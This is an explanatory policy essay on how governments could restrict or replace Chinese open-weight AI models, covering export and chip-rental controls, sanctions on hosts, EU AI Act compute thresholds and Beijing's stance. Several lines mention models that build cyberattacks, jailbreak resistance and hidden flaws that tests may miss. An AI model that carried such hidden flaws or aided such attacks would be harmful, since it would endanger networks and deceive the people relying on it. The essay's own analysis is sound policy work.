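The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. In a report published on 20 November, the committees conclude that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

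The committees compare the models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think AI models will be harder to deal with, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

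The committees are right that models are harder to trace than Huawei's equipment, but their comparison makes models seem harder to replace than they are. Carriers had to send workers up towers to remove Huawei's radios, while a business that rents Qwen from a host can often switch to another model by editing and retesting its prompts. The committees say replacement can take months, which is more plausible for a company that has fine-tuned a model and built its software around it. Such a company can keep running its copy if relations with China break down, which a customer of a closed Chinese service could not do.

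### Why a ban is hard to enforce

The US government can cut off a closed model quickly. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a directive, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone that evening. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work for open models, but only at certain chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is gone once a developer has published the weights, because thousands of people may then have copies, including on machines that no government knows about.

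Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they don't stop Americans from using Chinese models. To do that, officials would have to rely on other powers, such as economic sanctions or a little-used Commerce Department rule that can block technology transactions with foreign adversaries. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit simply downloading a model. A court could treat the model file as "information", which is exempt, instead of as a service the government can control.

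The licence for Kimi K3 weakens that defence for American hosts. Most companies that sell access to the model need an agreement with Moonshot, and Interconnected points out that a contract is clearly a transaction. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list that prohibits doing business with it, a host that kept paying Moonshot would be breaking the law. Officials could identify the hosts without searching private computers, because the hosts advertise the model.

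If the government imposed these sanctions, large hosts would soon stop selling K3, and most small businesses would lose access because running the model takes at least twenty data-centre chips. A bank with its own chips that had already downloaded the weights for internal use would have no contract to cancel, and an attacker with a copy would ignore the sanctions. The sanctions would therefore mostly affect law-abiding customers who can't afford their own hardware. They would also do little about DeepSeek R1, which any host can sell under the permissive MIT licence without dealing with DeepSeek.

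Officials could write a ban that also covered downloads and private use. The headline of *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) calls such a ban "nearly impossible to enforce". That is true of individuals, but a listed company or a hospital would probably obey a ban even if it was unlikely to be caught breaking it. Products would be harder cases if their suppliers didn't disclose that they were built on a Chinese model.

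### Chip export controls

Governments can restrict chips more easily than the models that are trained and run on them. The US has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can rent the same chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides them with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated it on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

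On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, restricting the rental of AI chips overseas. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China and Russia must now identify who is using their chips. Sellers also need additional licences to supply chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the measure as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and revise later. The House has passed a bill to write controls on remote access into law, and senators have proposed tracking chips and reviewing export licences.

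These controls can slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't affect weights already published. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the new rule and the American labs' defences against distillation. It is too soon to know how badly the rule will hurt them. Open releases take months to prepare, so those of late 2026 mostly reflect computing power the labs had before November.

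A shortage of chips already gives Chinese labs a reason to let other companies run their models. Tighter chip controls could make those models weaker while giving the labs more reason to release them openly, at least until the labs have too few chips to train models worth releasing.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI as well as general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of these models must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

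Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. The reasoning is that a company building on the model can already inspect the weights and the published description of how the model works. But the weights show little about where the training data came from, so the copyright policy and the data summary are still required.

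The Act's test of openness requires public weights, information about the model's design and use, and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Unlike the Open Source Initiative's test, it does not require training code. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research, set a threshold based on the number of users, or require a separate agreement for some commercial uses. The licences for Kimi K3 and Llama appear to fail the test, while DeepSeek R1's MIT licence passes.

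Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, have the same duties whatever licence they use. They must notify the Commission, test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Lawmakers did not relax these duties for open developers because publishing the weights makes a model easier to study but no less capable of harm.

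The Act presumes systemic risk once the total computation used for training exceeds 10^25 operations. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and about six trillion tokens, comes to roughly 1.2 × 10^24, about an eighth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 and is well over it. A model with GLM-5.2's 40 billion active parameters would cross the line after about 42 trillion tokens.

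Training computation is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it predicts danger poorly. DeepSeek's small distilled models, for example, learned a great deal from R1 with very little training. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the computation threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not dangerous.

### When a company that fine-tunes a model takes on duties

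Someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model can become its provider under the EU AI Act, with duties of their own. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the computation used in the modification at one-third of that used to train the original model.

If a Dutch insurer fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 old claims letters of 1,000 tokens each, one pass adjusting every weight would take about 1.9 × 10^18 operations. The threshold, a third of the compute used in the original training, is about 3.8 × 10^23 operations, or 200,000 times as much. The insurer would have to train on two trillion tokens to reach it. Even then, its duties, such as summarising the new training data, would cover only its own changes.

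Many developers don't disclose how much computation they used to train their models. If the insurer can't estimate the figure, it compares its own training with a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is more than 17,000 times the computation the insurer would use. Almost no ordinary customer will become a model provider by fine-tuning.

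How the insurer uses the model matters more. Few of the Act's requirements apply if the insurer only sorts letters with it, but using it to set prices for people's health insurance counts as high-risk, and the insurer then has to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. An open licence on the underlying model doesn't remove those duties.

Recent changes have mainly concerned when the duties for high-risk uses take effect. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers took up a Commission proposal to postpone them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Developers of models on the market before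 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That should matter more to Meta or Alibaba, which do a lot of business in Europe, than to a Chinese start-up with no European office. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but for open weights such an order would affect hosts and websites, not private copies.

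### China's support for openness and control

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". His next theme was the need to "ensure security and controllability", as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI gives them equal emphasis. Some observers took the remark about open source as a promise to keep publishing models, but the phrase had already appeared in a national AI plan in 2017, before today's language models existed.

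Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. The government has the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably found the risks acceptable. They also had much to gain, since open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on American labs' prices while Washington restricts China's access to chips.

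Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents organise. Reaching a large audience in China means using platforms that check identities and monitor users, and Chinese models have some political limits trained into them. A dissident could run a retrained model privately, but the best models need expensive hardware, and any campaign would still have to use those platforms.

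He thinks hacking is a more likely reason for a crackdown, because a model that can break into American networks can also break into Chinese ones, and anyone can download it. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego makes a similar argument in Shen (2026). He says that as open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide, as the US did, that they are "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

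Later events have tested this argument, though not conclusively. The House committees cite an American lab's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Z.ai had published the weights after a two-week delay, and there is no sign that the Chinese government tried to stop it. In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it does, American companies could lose access to future Chinese models even if Washington does nothing, though they would keep the ones they had downloaded.

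### Public support for American open models

The House committees say that American businesses choose Chinese models because no American open model matches them on price and performance, so their first group of recommendations is to build an alternative. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairmen want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power and tell agencies to use their models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress has also been considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

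Subsidizing open-weight models would help customers no matter which country's models they feared depending on, and it would require no ban. But a subsidy might pay for models that companies would have published anyway. Meta released Muse Spark Open a month before the committees reported, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo eleven days after the report. Public money would probably achieve more if it went to models like Olmo, whose data and code are also published, because companies have much less reason to pay for those.

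### The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) addresses the problem that nobody can plan around American open releases, because companies make them when it suits them. The leading labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The think tank proposes that Congress grant this protection to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

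The government would not have to pay for any training, and dangerous models would stay closed, but the right release delay is hard to set. The best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by roughly four to eight months, so a model published after a year would be worse than what customers could already get. If a lab published after three months, it would give up much of the income that pays for its next model, and it might decide that antitrust protection wasn't worth the loss.

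Part of the institute's case against Chinese models is also out of date. The institute cites the government's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models, but GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks much better in July 2026.

### Release conditions tied to dangerous abilities

Nobody can recall published weights, a problem that Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing before release would address. A regulator could test a version that experts had deliberately retrained for hacking or biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and forbid publication if its capabilities exceeded a fixed limit. Developers could release less capable models freely. The EU's systemic-risk duties partly address the problem, but they depend mainly on how much computation was used to train the model and leave much of the judgment to the developer.

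A national rule binds only the developers under that country's jurisdiction. If the United States held back a model and a Chinese lab published an equally dangerous one two months later, Americans would have gained two months to prepare and lost some business. That delay could help against hacking, since defenders can use it to repair flaws, but it would help less against biological threats, since those defences take years to build. The rule would work much better if China adopted something similar, and Webster's account suggests that Beijing might do so to protect its own networks. Regulators would also have to agree on how much retraining a model must withstand before they call it safe, which researchers have not settled.

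### Restrictions on Chinese models

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, warnings won't be enough. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list that would let buyers check which models a product contains.

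Limits of this kind make sense for a power grid or a weapons contractor, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous and the operator can afford an alternative. The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss such flaws. The same argument applies to American models, whose weights outsiders usually can't inspect, but the US government has more power over an American supplier.

Restrictions on use would do little to stop criminal misuse. The committees cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding American companies to use DeepSeek would not have stopped that attacker, and it could deprive defenders of a tool that is useful when closed models refuse to help, as they did with Hugging Face.

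A bill of materials would also need a definition of "Chinese model." Composer 2 would presumably count, since Anysphere built it on Kimi's weights. The Jerusalem Post lists Thinking Machines' Inkling among the American alternatives, but the company began fine-tuning it on text written by Kimi K2.5. A rule based only on the origin of a model's weights would not account for that training, and extending the rule to training data would require records that most developers don't publish.
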